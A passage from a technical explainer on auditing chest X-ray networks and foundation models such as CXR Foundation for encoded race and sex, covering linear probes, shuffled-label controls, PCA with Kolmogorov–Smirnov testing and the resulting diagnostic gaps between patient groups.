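The same imbalance biases the probe's probabilities towards the largest group. Askari and Golnari correct for this by dividing each probability by the group's share of the training data and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Suppose a probe gives one image 0.70 for White, 0.10 for Asian and 0.20 for Black. With the CheXpert shares, the corrected values are 0.20, 0.15 and 0.65. The most likely group changes from White to Black because the probe's 0.20 for Black is well above that group's share of the data.

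### What to compare the probe with

Glocker and colleagues ran their probe, SPLIT, on several DenseNet-121 backbones. The table gives AUROCs for White, Asian and Black patients, in that order. The sex columns show how well the probe tells men from women within each racial group. The last two rows are complete networks trained end to end to predict race or sex.

| Network | Race, CheXpert | Race, MIMIC-CXR | Sex, CheXpert | Sex, MIMIC-CXR |
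|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.70, 0.75, 0.67 | 0.67, 0.73, 0.68 | 0.86, 0.82, 0.87 | 0.85, 0.81, 0.87 |
| ImageNet | 0.77, 0.79, 0.78 | 0.77, 0.79, 0.78 | 0.92, 0.91, 0.93 | 0.92, 0.89, 0.92 |
| Disease, all patients | 0.78, 0.80, 0.78 | 0.80, 0.77, 0.81 | 0.95, 0.91, 0.94 | 0.94, 0.92, 0.94 |
| Disease, White patients only (race) or men only (sex) | 0.77, 0.79, 0.79 | 0.79, 0.77, 0.80 | 0.94, 0.91, 0.93 | 0.93, 0.89, 0.94 |
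| Trained on the attribute | 0.96, 0.96, 0.97 | 0.97, 0.97, 0.98 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Multitask (disease, sex and race) | 0.95, 0.96, 0.96 | 0.97, 0.96, 0.97 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |

The random-weights backbone is untrained and transforms the image in a fixed way, so only the probe on top learns. The AUROC of 0.67 for Black patients therefore shows how well a probe can do on untrained features, and a disease network's performance above 0.5 can't all be attributed to its training. This is less surprising given that Gichoya and colleagues could predict race above chance from X-rays shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels. The random baseline has to come from the same architecture as the network under audit, because the result varies between designs. Glocker and colleagues found that random weights gave an AUROC of only 0.58 for Black patients with a ResNet-34, a different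 design whose embedding has 512 numbers.

A probe on a network trained to classify the everyday photographs in ImageNet reached 0.78 for Black patients in CheXpert, the same as a probe on the disease network. Race was therefore already recoverable before disease training. The disease networks started from these same ImageNet weights, so the two rows compare the weights before and after that training. Disease training changed the CheXpert figures for race by at most 0.01. In MIMIC-CXR it raised the figure for Black patients from 0.78 to 0.81 and lowered the one for Asian patients from 0.79 to 0.77. It raised the figures for sex by up to 0.03.

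A network can learn race because race correlates with disease in its training data. Training only on White patients removes that correlation, since race no longer varies. If the correlation were the source of the signal, the probe should do worse on this network's embeddings, but it reached 0.79 for Black patients, against 0.78 for the network trained on everyone. The men-only network gave almost the same result for sex. However, the single-group networks also started from ImageNet weights, so they inherited features that already separated the groups. The control shows that a network can produce embeddings that separate racial groups without being trained on several of them, but it can't show that a network trained on several groups makes no use of the difference.

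The network trained directly on race reaches 0.96 to 0.97 in CheXpert. This score is the upper reference for the probe. If it had been only 0.60, we could learn little about the disease network from a low probe score, because the images would contain little information about race.

AUROC compresses differences as it approaches 1, so it helps to convert it into a distance. If the probe's scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation in both groups, then $\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $d$ is the distance between the group means in standard deviations and $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For Black patients in CheXpert, $d$ is about 0.6 for random weights, 1.1 for the disease network and 2.7 for the network trained on race, so the disease network is much closer to the untrained network than to the one trained on race.

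### Shuffled labels

Another control keeps the embeddings and scrambles the attribute labels. It is adapted from Hewitt and Liang (2019), who asked in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* whether an accurate probe shows what a representation encodes or only what the probe can memorise. They probed the language model ELMo for parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising the words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. They call the difference between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe but only 4.5 for the probe with a hidden layer, so the second probe's high accuracy was weak evidence of what ELMo encodes.

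An X-ray audit can adapt Hewitt and Liang's control task by assigning random labels to patients instead of words. The auditor gives each patient a random race in the real proportions, applies it to all of that patient's images, and fits the probe again. Hewitt and Liang's words recur in the test text, but a correctly split audit has no patient in both the training and test sets, so memorising can't help and the AUROC should be about 0.5. A clearly higher AUROC is a sign that patients have leaked between the sets. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a control task more loosely, as random labels assigned to inputs. Shuffling labels across individual X-rays would not reveal the leak, because each patient's images would have conflicting labels and the probe could not memorise a consistent one.

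Repeating the shuffle 100 times also gives the range of AUROCs expected by chance. If $k$ of the shuffled probes have an AUROC at least as high as the real probe's, the p-value is $(1+k)/101$. This test is useful with a few hundred patients, but with tens of thousands even a trivial difference will be statistically significant.

Later work has criticised control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels make an unnatural task, best solved by memorising the known words and guessing the most common label for the rest. In an audit split by patient, no test case appears in the training data, so the probe could only guess the most common label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the language model under the probe had random weights. The control score therefore depends on the representation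 as well as the probe, and subtracting it doesn't correct for the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations, which penalises complicated probes. These objections apply mostly to the subtraction, and shuffled labels can still be used to find leaks.

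### Why a positive probe is not enough

The ImageNet row is the best argument against treating a probe result as evidence that a network uses race. That network has never produced a disease score for an X-ray, so it has no diagnosis for race to influence. If a probe result of 0.78 proved that a disease network uses race, it would prove the same about a classifier of everyday photographs. Glocker and colleagues regard the ImageNet network as a likely real example of scenario B, in which two unrelated tasks use the same features with different weights.

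The probe learns its own weights $v$, and none of the five steps involves the disease weights $w_j$, so $v$ can separate the groups perfectly even when the difference between them does not affect the disease logits. A positive probe result is still necessary evidence of a group difference in the logits, because a good probe would detect any such difference.

The final embedding must encode race for the prediction layer to use it, but not for earlier layers to use it. A network could in principle detect race in an early layer, apply a different rule to each group, and pass on only its evidence about disease. If that evidence had the same distribution in both groups, a probe on the final embedding would not detect race, even though race had affected every diagnosis.

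### The multitask model

Glocker and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by training a DenseNet-121 to predict disease, sex and race together. The network has one shared backbone and a separate prediction layer for each task, so all three sets of labels shape the same embedding. They reasoned that if race or sex were closely tied to disease in these data, the tasks would use similar directions in the embedding, and information about one would help predict another.

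The disease AUROC barely changed. In CheXpert, it was 0.86 for both "no finding" and pleural effusion, compared with 0.87 for the single-task network, and in MIMIC-CXR it stayed at 0.85 and 0.90, respectively. The multitask network also predicted race and sex almost as well as networks trained only to predict them. Its average AUROC was higher than the probes' by about 0.17 for race and 0.07 for sex.

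The researchers infer that race and sex may not be informative for detecting disease in this setting. They also consider whether a single-task network already encodes race and sex, in which case adding the labels would change nothing. If so, they argue, the probe on the single-task network should perform about as well as the multitask model, and it does not.

The answer shows that the single-task network encodes race more weakly than it could, but the encoding may still be strong enough to matter. If a network's "no finding" scores were normally distributed and a tenth of a standard deviation higher for Black patients than for everyone else, their FPR would rise from 0.20 to 0.23, an increase as large as the original gap in CheXpert. A shift of that size would separate the groups with an AUROC of only 0.53, and the probes reached 0.78. A constant AUROC is also weak evidence that the encoding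 doesn't matter, because such a shift doesn't change the ranking within each group.

The error rates for each group did change. The FPR for "no finding" in CheXpert was 0.20 for both women and men with the single-task network, but 0.23 for women and 0.18 for men with the multitask network. In MIMIC-CXR, the TPR for effusion in Black patients fell from 0.79 to 0.74. These changes are large compared with the standard deviation of about 0.006 that the researchers found when they retrained their main disease networks with different random seeds. But the direction of the changes wasn't consistent. In the multitask ResNet-34, the FPR for "no finding" in CheXpert was 0.17 for women and 0.22 for men, the reverse of the DenseNet result. The multitask experiment is therefore better evidence that race and sex add little to the ranking of patients than that they don't affect the diagnoses.

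### Radiologists and newer networks

The probe has since become a standard test for foundation models, which are large networks trained once on broad data and reused for many tasks. Yang and colleagues applied it to CheXzero, a model trained on MIMIC-CXR images and their written reports. Logistic regression on CheXzero's frozen embeddings reached an AUROC of 0.92 for sex, 0.78 for Black patients and 0.83 for Black women on a balanced set of 480 X-rays. Three radiologists who read the same X-rays barely beat chance on race.

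The comparison supports the claim that embeddings hold information about race that experts don't ordinarily see, but it has limits. The probe learned from labelled examples, while Yang and colleagues deliberately gave the radiologists no practice, so the study doesn't show whether radiologists could learn the task. The radiologists also had to pick one category per image. A single yes-or-no answer gives an AUROC equal to the average of the TPR and one minus the FPR, and reducing the scores of Glocker and colleagues' CheXpert probe to such answers would cut its AUROC for Black patients from 0.78 to 0.71. The reported interval of 0.77 to 0.78 is also implausibly narrow. If a quarter of the 480 images came from Black patients, sampling error alone would give an interval of roughly 0.73 to 0.83.

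Yang and colleagues' probe can't establish that this encoding explains why CheXzero underdiagnoses some groups, though they suggest it could. A network trained only on photographs, which made no disease predictions that could be biased, gave the same 0.78 for Black patients in MIMIC-CXR.

Two audits from 2026 extend the probe to more models. One, by Kim and colleagues, tested six models whose training data did not overlap with MIMIC-CXR. For race, they compared only Black and White patients, and the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, with a mean of 0.83. The AUROC for sex was 0.942. Removing the linear signal for either attribute barely changed disease detection.

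Askari and Golnari used 15,000 CheXpert patients and averaged each patient's embeddings before fitting the probe. For race, the AUROC averaged over the groups was 0.68 with BiomedCLIP (trained on biomedical images and captions), 0.76 with DINOv2 (trained on general images) and 0.78 with RAD-DINO (DINOv2 trained further on chest X-rays, including CheXpert). For sex, the AUROCs were 0.89, 0.98 and 1.00, respectively. DINOv2 came within 0.02 of RAD-DINO on both attributes without the further training on X-rays, which repeats the ImageNet result with much stronger networks. Sex was almost perfectly recoverable from DINOv2 and RAD-DINO embeddings, compared with an AUROC of about 0.95 for the DenseNet disease networks.

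Probe results for race from different audits are not directly comparable. Distinguishing Black patients from White patients is a different task from distinguishing Black patients from all others, and averaging over a patient's images reduces noise compared with using a single image.

### Linear or nonlinear

An auditor could replace the logistic regression with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with at least one hidden layer, which can also find information that no weighted sum of the embedding's values reveals. The linear probe is better for checking what a disease network's diagnosis could draw on, because the network's prediction layer is also linear. An MLP probe is better for checking whether the embedding contains the information in any form, which matters if a developer plans to put a deeper classifier on the embedding or continue training the backbone.

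In some tests, an MLP has predicted race little better than a linear probe. On RAD-DINO, Askari and Golnari found 0.802 with a linear probe and 0.804 with an MLP. The gap is much larger after the linear signal has been removed. With an MLP, Kim and colleagues still recovered sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91 after that removal. A linear probe at 0.5 therefore doesn't prove that the embedding is free of the attribute.

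An MLP can also memorise more than a linear probe, so the shuffled-label control is more important for it. Hewitt and Liang found that dropout, the usual remedy, did not reliably make their MLP probes more selective. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

On BiomedCLIP embeddings, Askari and Golnari's MLP predicted race less well than the linear probe, 0.683 against 0.704. An MLP with enough hidden units can reproduce any linear probe, so its lower score must come from the fitting, not from information missing in the embeddings.

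### How a bad fit looks like absence

A probe can score low because the embedding doesn't encode race or sex, or because the probe is poorly fitted. One cause of a poor fit is having too few patients. The MIMIC-CXR training set contains 1,110 Asian patients, and the probe has 1,024 weights for each group. With hardly any penalty on the weights, the probe can fit chance patterns in those patients, which lowers its score on new patients.

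Penalising the weights too heavily is the opposite error, and it is harder to notice. As $\lambda$ grows, the fitted weights $v$ shrink towards a multiple of $\tilde{\mu}_1 - \tilde{\mu}_0$, the difference between the two groups' average embeddings. Stopping gradient descent after a few steps has a similar effect. Such a probe ignores correlations between positions in the embedding, which can hold most of the signal. For example, two positions might each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.98 within each group, with group means that differ by 0.2 in the first position only. A heavily penalised probe uses only the first position and gets an AUROC of 0.56. A well-fitted probe subtracts the second position from the first, which cancels most of the shared variation, and reaches 0.76. An over-penalised probe is therefore weakest on attributes that are recoverable but not prominent,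 which are the ones an auditor most needs a probe to find.

Smaller choices in how the probe is trained also affect its AUROC. Askari and Golnari fitted linear probes to the same RAD-DINO embeddings with two recipes that differed in class weighting, learning rate and training length, among other things. The first recipe gave an AUROC of 0.78 for race and 0.90 for age, and the second gave 0.80 and 0.87. A difference of 0.02 or 0.03 between two published audits may therefore come entirely from the training recipe.

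Jabbour and colleagues retrained the final layers of a network on 1,296 X-rays from a single hospital and reached an AUROC of only 0.66. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that mismatched labels between the datasets explain the low figure. The small sample may also be part of the reason. The interval ran from 0.54 to 0.79, so the result is compatible with the figures that Glocker and colleagues got from much larger datasets.

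Before reporting that an attribute is absent, the auditor should refit the probe with values of $\lambda$ spanning several powers of ten, and with a quarter, half and all of the training patients. If the validation AUROC is still rising with the number of patients, the final figure is only a lower bound. Sex is a good positive control, since a probe that can't recover it from a trained chest X-ray network probably has a fault in the pipeline. The auditor can also plant a signal of known size, as Sharma did to validate a later step of the audit. To do this, the auditor shifts the embeddings of a random half of the patients slightly along one direction and checks that the probe can tell them from the rest. A null result can't rule out a signal smaller than the smallest shift the probe detects.

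## Computing principal components and comparing subgroups along them

A positive probe result does not show whether race or sex is prominent in the embeddings. To check, the auditor runs a principal component analysis (PCA) on the same embeddings and compares the patient groups along the leading components.

### From the covariance matrix to the components

PCA begins with centring, which means subtracting the average embedding $m$ from every embedding $x_i$. The covariance matrix

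$$C = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - m)(x_i - m)^\top$$

then records how the positions in the embedding vary together. For a DenseNet-121 it has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns. The diagonal holds the variance of each position, and the other entries hold the covariance of each pair.

Along any direction $u$ of length 1, the variance of the embeddings is $u^\top C u$. The direction that makes this as large as possible satisfies

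$$C u = \lambda u,$$

which makes it an eigenvector of $C$, a vector that the matrix stretches without turning. The stretching factor $\lambda$, the eigenvalue, equals the variance along $u$. Component 1 is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Component 2 is the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to component 1, and each later component is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Component $k$ explains a share $\lambda_k / \sum_l \lambda_l$ of the total variance, and image $i$ sits at $t_{ik} = u_k \cdot (x_i - m)$ along it. The last step is the projection.

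Suppose an embedding has only two positions, each with a variance of 5, and their covariance is 3. The eigenvalues are 8 and 2. Component 1 points along $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and explains 80% of the variance, and component 2 points along $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ and explains 20%. An image that lies 3 above the mean in the first position and 1 above it in the second projects to 2.83 on component 1 and 1.41 on component 2. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so different software can produce a mirrored plot of the same data.

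### Choices before fitting

The auditor can fit PCA to the raw embeddings or standardise each position first, as for the probe. With raw embeddings, the positions that vary most dominate the components. If two unrelated positions have standard deviations of 10 and 1, component 1 follows the larger one and explains 99% of the variance, whereas after standardising each component explains half. Raw embeddings keep the scale on which the prediction layer's weights operate. Standardising gives a nearly constant position as much influence as one that varies a lot between patients. Glocker and colleagues don't mention standardising in their method description. For a later study they used scikit-learn, whose PCA function centres the data without rescaling it, so their components probably come from raw embeddings. Running both versions takes little time and shows whether the subgroup results agree.

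The make-up of the sample also affects the components, because differences between groups are part of the variance. If a group makes up a share $p$ of the sample and its mean lies a distance $\delta$ from everyone else's along some direction, the difference adds $p(1-p)\delta^2$ to the variance in that direction. Black patients account for 7% of the CheXpert test images, which gives $0.067\,\delta^2$. A sample with three equal racial groups gives $0.222\,\delta^2$, more than three times as much. Race is therefore more likely to show up in the leading components of a balanced sample. Glocker and colleagues used the resampled test set. Weighting each image's term in $C$ by its selection probability instead gives the same matrix on average, without the noise of random draws. Either way, all groups need to share one set of components, because fitting PCA to each group separately makes "component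 1" a different direction for each and the comparison meaningless.

When two eigenvalues are close, the order and direction of their components depend on which patients are in the sample. For $n$ independent patients, the standard error of an eigenvalue $\lambda$ is roughly $\lambda\sqrt{2/n}$. In *Risk of Bias in Chest X-ray Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2022), components 2 and 3 of the single-task disease network explain 9.0% and 7.9% of the variance in CheXpert. With 300 patients, each eigenvalue would have a standard error of about 8%, so the two components could swap places or blend in another sample. With the 12,866 patients in the test set, the standard error is about 1%.

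Glocker and colleagues inspect four components. In the same network these explain 31.2%, 9.0%, 7.9% and 5.1% of the variance, or 53% in all, and the other 1,020 components explain the remaining 47%. Four is convenient for plotting but has no other justification. The tests described below run automatically, so an auditor can extend them to enough components to explain, say, 90% of the variance.

### Plotting the same patients four times

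The procedure that Glocker and colleagues propose starts with scatter plots of the first four components, taken two at a time. They show 3,000 images, 1,000 from each racial group. (They describe these as 3,000 patients, but the CheXpert test set has only 879 Black patients, so some people must appear more than once.)

They then colour the same points by disease, by sex, by race and by age. For disease they use "no finding" and pleural effusion, because no image can have both labels, and mark everything else as "other". Along the edges of each plot they draw the marginal distributions, which show the spread of each group's values along one component. Scaling each group's curve to the same area, as they did in a later study, keeps a large group from looking different merely because its curve is taller.

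In the plots, the auditor finds the component that separates the disease groups and checks whether it also separates the sexes or racial groups. If it does, Glocker and colleagues take this as a strong indication of scenario C, in which disease and the attribute are entangled and the network may use the attribute. If no pattern appears in the embeddings or logits, they are "carefully optimistic" about scenario B, in which the two tasks share features but weight them differently.

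In the single-task network, the disease groups separated clearly along component 1, and the plots showed no obvious pattern for sex or race. Younger patients clustered on the "no finding" side, as expected, because young patients in CheXpert are more often healthy. This confirms that the plots can reveal an association between a patient characteristic and disease when it is strong enough.

### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction

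Small differences are hard to see in a plot, so Glocker and colleagues also test them. The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the cumulative curves of two groups. If $F_1(t)$ is the share of group 1 with a value of $t$ or less, and $F_2(t)$ is the same for group 2, the test statistic is the largest vertical gap between the curves:

$$D = \max_t \lvert F_1(t) - F_2(t) \rvert .$$

Say four women have the values 1, 2, 3 and 6 on a component and four men have 4, 5, 7 and 8. At $t = 3$, the curve for women is at 0.75 and the curve for men is at 0. This is the largest gap between the curves, so $D = 0.75$. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both groups came from the same distribution. For a given $D$, the p-value shrinks as the groups grow.

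The test responds to any difference in distribution. Two normal distributions with the same mean, one with twice the standard deviation of the other, have a $D$ of 0.16, although a comparison of means would find no difference. This sensitivity is useful for a first look at an embedding, but the auditor can't tell from a significant result whether one group is shifted towards the diseased side or just more spread out.

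For each network, Glocker and colleagues ran five comparisons (disease, three pairs of racial groups, and sex) on the four components and on two logits, or 30 tests. At a 5% level, one or two of 30 tests would come out significant by chance even if no groups differed. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the results that the auditor declares significant. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and replaces the one at rank $r$ by

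$$p_{(r)} \cdot \frac{m}{r}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{m}\right),$$

with a cap at 1 and an adjustment that keeps the corrected values in order. The sum in brackets makes the correction valid however the tests depend on each other. They do depend here, since the same Black patients appear in the comparison with White patients and in the one with Asian patients. For 30 tests the sum is about 4, so the smallest p-value is multiplied by 120 and the largest by 4.

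Such a strict correction is right for an auditor who wants to avoid false accusations, but it makes real differences harder to detect, so it is less suitable for showing that groups do not differ.

### Where disease, sex and race appear

These are the corrected p-values that Glocker and colleagues report for CheXpert. The "disease" column compares "no finding" with pleural effusion.

| Component | Disease | White/Asian | Asian/Black | Black/White | Male/female |
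|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task, 1 | <0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.019 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Single-task, 2 | 0.010 | 1.00 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 0.25 |
| Single-task, 3 | <0.0001 | 0.024 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Single-task, 4 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Multitask, 1 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 0.00025 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |
| Multitask, 2 | <0.0001 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Multitask, 3 | 0.092 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 0.029 |
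| Multitask, 4 | 0.034 | <0.0001 | 0.077 | <0.0001 | 0.018 |

In the single-task network, component 1 separates the disease groups. Male and female patients do not differ significantly on it, but Asian and Black patients do. That difference is small. If the test used 1,000 images per group, the corrected p-value of 0.019 corresponds to a $D$ of about 0.08, roughly what a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation would produce. The probe on the same network separated Black patients from the rest by about 1.1 standard deviations, so most of the information about race that it found must lie in other directions.

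The two distributions for sex can differ despite the p-value of 1.00, because with 30 tests the correction turns any p-value above 0.25, and some smaller ones, into 1.00. Reversing the correction gives uncorrected p-values for sex of about 0.04 on component 2 and 0.02 on component 4, each of which would be significant in a single test. The single-task network probably encodes sex weakly along its leading components, which would fit the probe's AUROC of about 0.95.

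The multitask network, which learned disease, sex and race together, has a very different layout. Sex dominates component 1, the disease groups separate best on component 2, and race appears mainly on components 3 and 4. On component 2, none of the four comparisons between patient groups is significant. Training on sex and race labels made both attributes prominent, so this network is a useful positive control for the single-task result. It shows what the plots look like when a network encodes sex and race strongly.

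The separation is less clean than the summary suggests. In the multitask network, component 1 separates the sexes, but the disease groups also differ on it (p < 0.0001), as do all three pairs of racial groups. In the single-task network, the disease groups differ on components 1, 2 and 3, and Black patients differ strongly from both other racial groups on component 2. Glocker and colleagues compare the subgroups on the component that "primarily" encodes disease, but other components also encode it.

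### Do orthogonal components mean unrelated tasks?

Glocker and colleagues infer from the multitask plots that the features that best distinguish disease, sex and race may be largely unrelated at the output, as in scenario B. One reason they give is that the components are orthogonal, but this is true of every PCA, whether or not the tasks are related. A covariance matrix is symmetric, so it always has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors.

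The toy task, with colour for disease and shape for race, shows why this matters. In scenario B, orange circles and blue crosses lie at 2 and −2 on the $x_1$ axis, and orange crosses and blue circles lie at 2 and −2 on the $x_2$ axis. Suppose that colour and shape are strongly correlated in the sample, with 45 orange circles, 5 orange crosses, 5 blue circles and 45 blue crosses. The variance is 3.6 along $x_1$ and 0.4 along $x_2$, and the two are uncorrelated. Component 1 is therefore $x_1$, which explains 90% of the variance, and component 2 is $x_2$. Although the components are perpendicular, component 1 separates the two colours and the two shapes equally. Orange objects and circles both average 1.8 on it, and blue objects and crosses both average −1.8.

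With 25 objects of each kind, the correlation disappears. Both variances are now 2, so PCA has no preferred direction. If the colours were slightly further apart than the shapes, component 1 would become the colour axis and component 2 the shape axis. Only the mix of objects differs between the two samples, and the best colour classifier is the same in both. An auditor who fits PCA to a sample in which race and disease are correlated can therefore find race on the disease component even when the network's weights do not use it, which is another reason to balance the sample first.

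The inference rests on where the groups differ, and here there is some real evidence. Sex and race could have turned up on component 2 of the multitask network, next to disease, and the tests found no significant difference there. To see how far this goes, the auditor can split the difference between two groups' average logits into one term per component:

$$w_j \cdot (\mu_1 - \mu_2) = \sum_{k} (w_j \cdot u_k)(\bar t_{1k} - \bar t_{2k}),$$

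where $\bar t_{1k}$ and $\bar t_{2k}$ are the groups' average positions on component $k$. Each component contributes the gap between the groups multiplied by the weight that the prediction layer puts on that component. A gap of zero on component 2 removes one term out of 1,024. The large gap between the sexes on component 1 still reaches the disease logit unless $w_j \cdot u_1$ is close to zero.

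The auditor has the prediction layer's weights and can compute $w_j \cdot u_k$ for every component, which is a more direct test than checking whether the plots look separate. Without that calculation, the p-value for disease on component 1 is a warning that $w_j \cdot u_1$ may not be zero, but it could also have a harmless explanation. The resampling matched the racial groups on age and disease but did not match the sexes. If the images with effusion and those without findings had different shares of women, disease would appear to differ on the sex component. Comparing the two disease groups separately among women and among men would settle this.

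### The audit of Google's chest X-ray model

The same group applied this procedure to a commercial model, CXR Foundation, in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023). AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray model analysis reveals race and sex bias* identifies it as a Google model. Google trained it on natural images and then on more than 800,000 chest X-rays, over 700,000 of them from India and the rest from the United States. This second stage used supervised contrastive learning, which pulls together the embeddings of images with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels. Software extracted the labels from radiology reports. Users sent an X-ray to an online service and got back its embedding, without access to the weights.

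The baseline was the single-task DenseNet-121 described above. The researchers passed the same 38,240 CheXpert test images through both models, resampled them and ran the tests on the first four components. These are the corrected p-values for CXR Foundation:

| Component | Disease | White/Asian | Asian/Black | Black/White | Male/female |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | <0.0001 | 0.96 | <0.0001 | 0.00031 | <0.0001 |
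| 2 | <0.0001 | 0.0013 | <0.0001 | 0.0044 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 1.00 | <0.0001 |
| 4 | 1.00 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 0.00018 | <0.0001 |

The main count covers components 1 to 3, on which the disease groups differ in both models. Four subgroup comparisons per component make 12 tests, of which 10 were significant for CXR Foundation and 4 for the baseline. With component 4 included, 14 of 16 tests were significant for CXR Foundation and 4 of 16 for the baseline. The researchers reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with one image per patient, so repeated X-rays of the same people don't explain the result.

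CXR Foundation therefore encodes sex and race more prominently than the baseline does. In particular, the sexes differ along the component that holds the most variance and also separates disease, but did not in the baseline. The number of significant tests is a poor guide to the size of these differences, so an auditor would learn more from the values of $D$.

According to the audit's text, the first three components explain more than 53% of the variance for the baseline and 37% for CXR Foundation. However, the per-component figures in the preprint by Glocker and colleagues add up to only 48% and 33% for three components, and reach 53% and 37% only when the fourth is included. The researchers conclude that CXR Foundation captures substantially more information that may be unrelated to disease. This is plausible, but the gap is weak evidence of bias. The baseline was trained to predict 14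 labels on CheXpert, which should concentrate its variance in a few directions related to those labels. A general-purpose model trained on other hospitals' images would spread its variance more widely even if it held no information about race.

### From components to diagnoses

The original preprint analyzed only the embeddings. For the published version, Glocker and colleagues also trained three disease classifiers on CXR Foundation's frozen embeddings of the CheXpert training images: a single linear layer, and small networks with three and five hidden layers. They scored each classifier on the resampled test set with Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, at a shared threshold.

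For "no finding", CXR Foundation's J for female patients was 6.8% to 7.8% below its average over the five subgroups. For pleural effusion, its J for Black patients was 10.7% to 11.6% below the average. AuntMinnie's article misreads these figures as drops relative to the baseline model. The baseline had gaps in the same direction, about 3% for female patients and 5% for Black patients by the same calculation, and CXR Foundation roughly doubled them.

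The size of the increase depends on the measure. The table compares the baseline with the linear layer on CXR Foundation's embeddings.

| Label and group | AUROC, baseline | AUROC, CXR Foundation | J, baseline | J, CXR Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No finding", female | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| "No finding", male | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Effusion, Black | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
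| Effusion, White | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

The gap between the sexes on "no finding" doubles from 0.04 to 0.08 in J but stays at 0.02 in AUROC. For effusion, the gap between Black and White patients grows from 0.03 to 0.07 in J and from 0.02 to 0.03 in AUROC. J describes performance at the threshold a hospital would use, so the larger gaps matter in practice. At that threshold, the linear layer detected 62% of effusions in Black patients, compared with 72% for the baseline.

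It is harder to say whether the prominent encoding of sex and race caused these gaps. Glocker and colleagues argue that if a backbone's features separate patients by a protected characteristic, a classifier trained on those features will probably learn a separate mechanism for each group. Their own multitask network is a partial counterexample, since it encodes sex on component 1 but had a J of 0.58 for "no finding" in CheXpert for both women and men. The audit's results for collapsed lung (pneumothorax) also complicate the argument. The linear layer did best on Black patients, with a J of 0.53 against 0.44 for White patients, although it used the same embeddings as for effusion. Differences along the components can't predict which group a classifier will perform worse on, or for which disease.

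The comparison also confounds the choice of model with how much of it was trained on CheXpert. The researchers trained the whole baseline network on CheXpert, but only the final layers on top of CXR Foundation, because Google did not release the weights. They acknowledge that freezing the backbone may partly explain the gaps. A better control would be a DenseNet trained on MIMIC-CXR, with its backbone frozen and only its prediction layer retrained on CheXpert. If that network showed the same gaps, the cause would be the frozen backbone rather than anything specific to foundation models.

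The paper concludes that CXR Foundation may be unsafe for clinical use. This seems a fair caution about frozen embeddings in general, and especially about using this model on patients like those in CheXpert without further checks. The evidence that the features' bias led to the disparities is weaker, since it comes from two models that differ in training data, training method and architecture.

### Commentary, response and later comparisons

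The journal published a commentary by Czum and Parr alongside the audit. Google doesn't appear to have replied to it directly, but has since dealt with the complaint about access. Google Research announced in *Helping everyone build AI for healthcare applications with open foundation models* that developers can download its chest X-ray model and fine-tune it, which would let them change how the backbone encodes patients. *Health AI Developer Foundations* (2024) describes CXR Foundation as a set of three models. The original contrastive model, the type that Glocker and colleagues audited, is kept for legacy support and comparison, so the audit's numbers don't carry over to the newer versions. In its model card, Google warns that performance may not generalise to other data sources and asks users to validate the model for their own task.

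Later comparisons show a less clear contrast between foundation models and ordinary networks. *Foundation Models Fail to Close* (2025), a conference abstract, compared a supervised network with RAD-DINO, DINOv2 and Google's model and found fairness gaps of similar size in all four. Replacing the CheXpert labels with labels extracted by a language model reduced the gaps for every architecture, which suggests that label error could explain part of what the audit measured. Another abstract, *Demographic Bias in Chest* (2025), tested classifiers built on the embeddings of RAD-DINO, CheXagent and Google's model and found larger differences in error rates between age groups than between sexes or racial groups. The 2023 audit coloured its scatter plots by age but ran no tests on age.

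## Why an embedding plot can hide or invent a subgroup difference

A linear probe and a plot of the leading principal components can give opposite impressions of the same embeddings. In the single-task disease network that Glocker and colleagues examined, a probe recovered sex with an AUROC above 0.90, yet the plots showed no visible difference between men and women. These results are compatible because a probe's performance depends on how far apart the groups are relative to the spread within them, whereas PCA ranks directions by total variance, most of which may be unrelated to the groups.

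### Variance and separation

Suppose two groups make up shares $p$ and $1-p$ of the sample. Their average embeddings are $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the difference is $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_2$, and both groups have the same within-group covariance $W$. The overall mean is $p\mu_1 + (1-p)\mu_2$, so the first group's mean lies $(1-p)\delta$ away from it and the second group's lies $-p\delta$ away. Adding the spread of the two means to the spread within the groups gives the total covariance:

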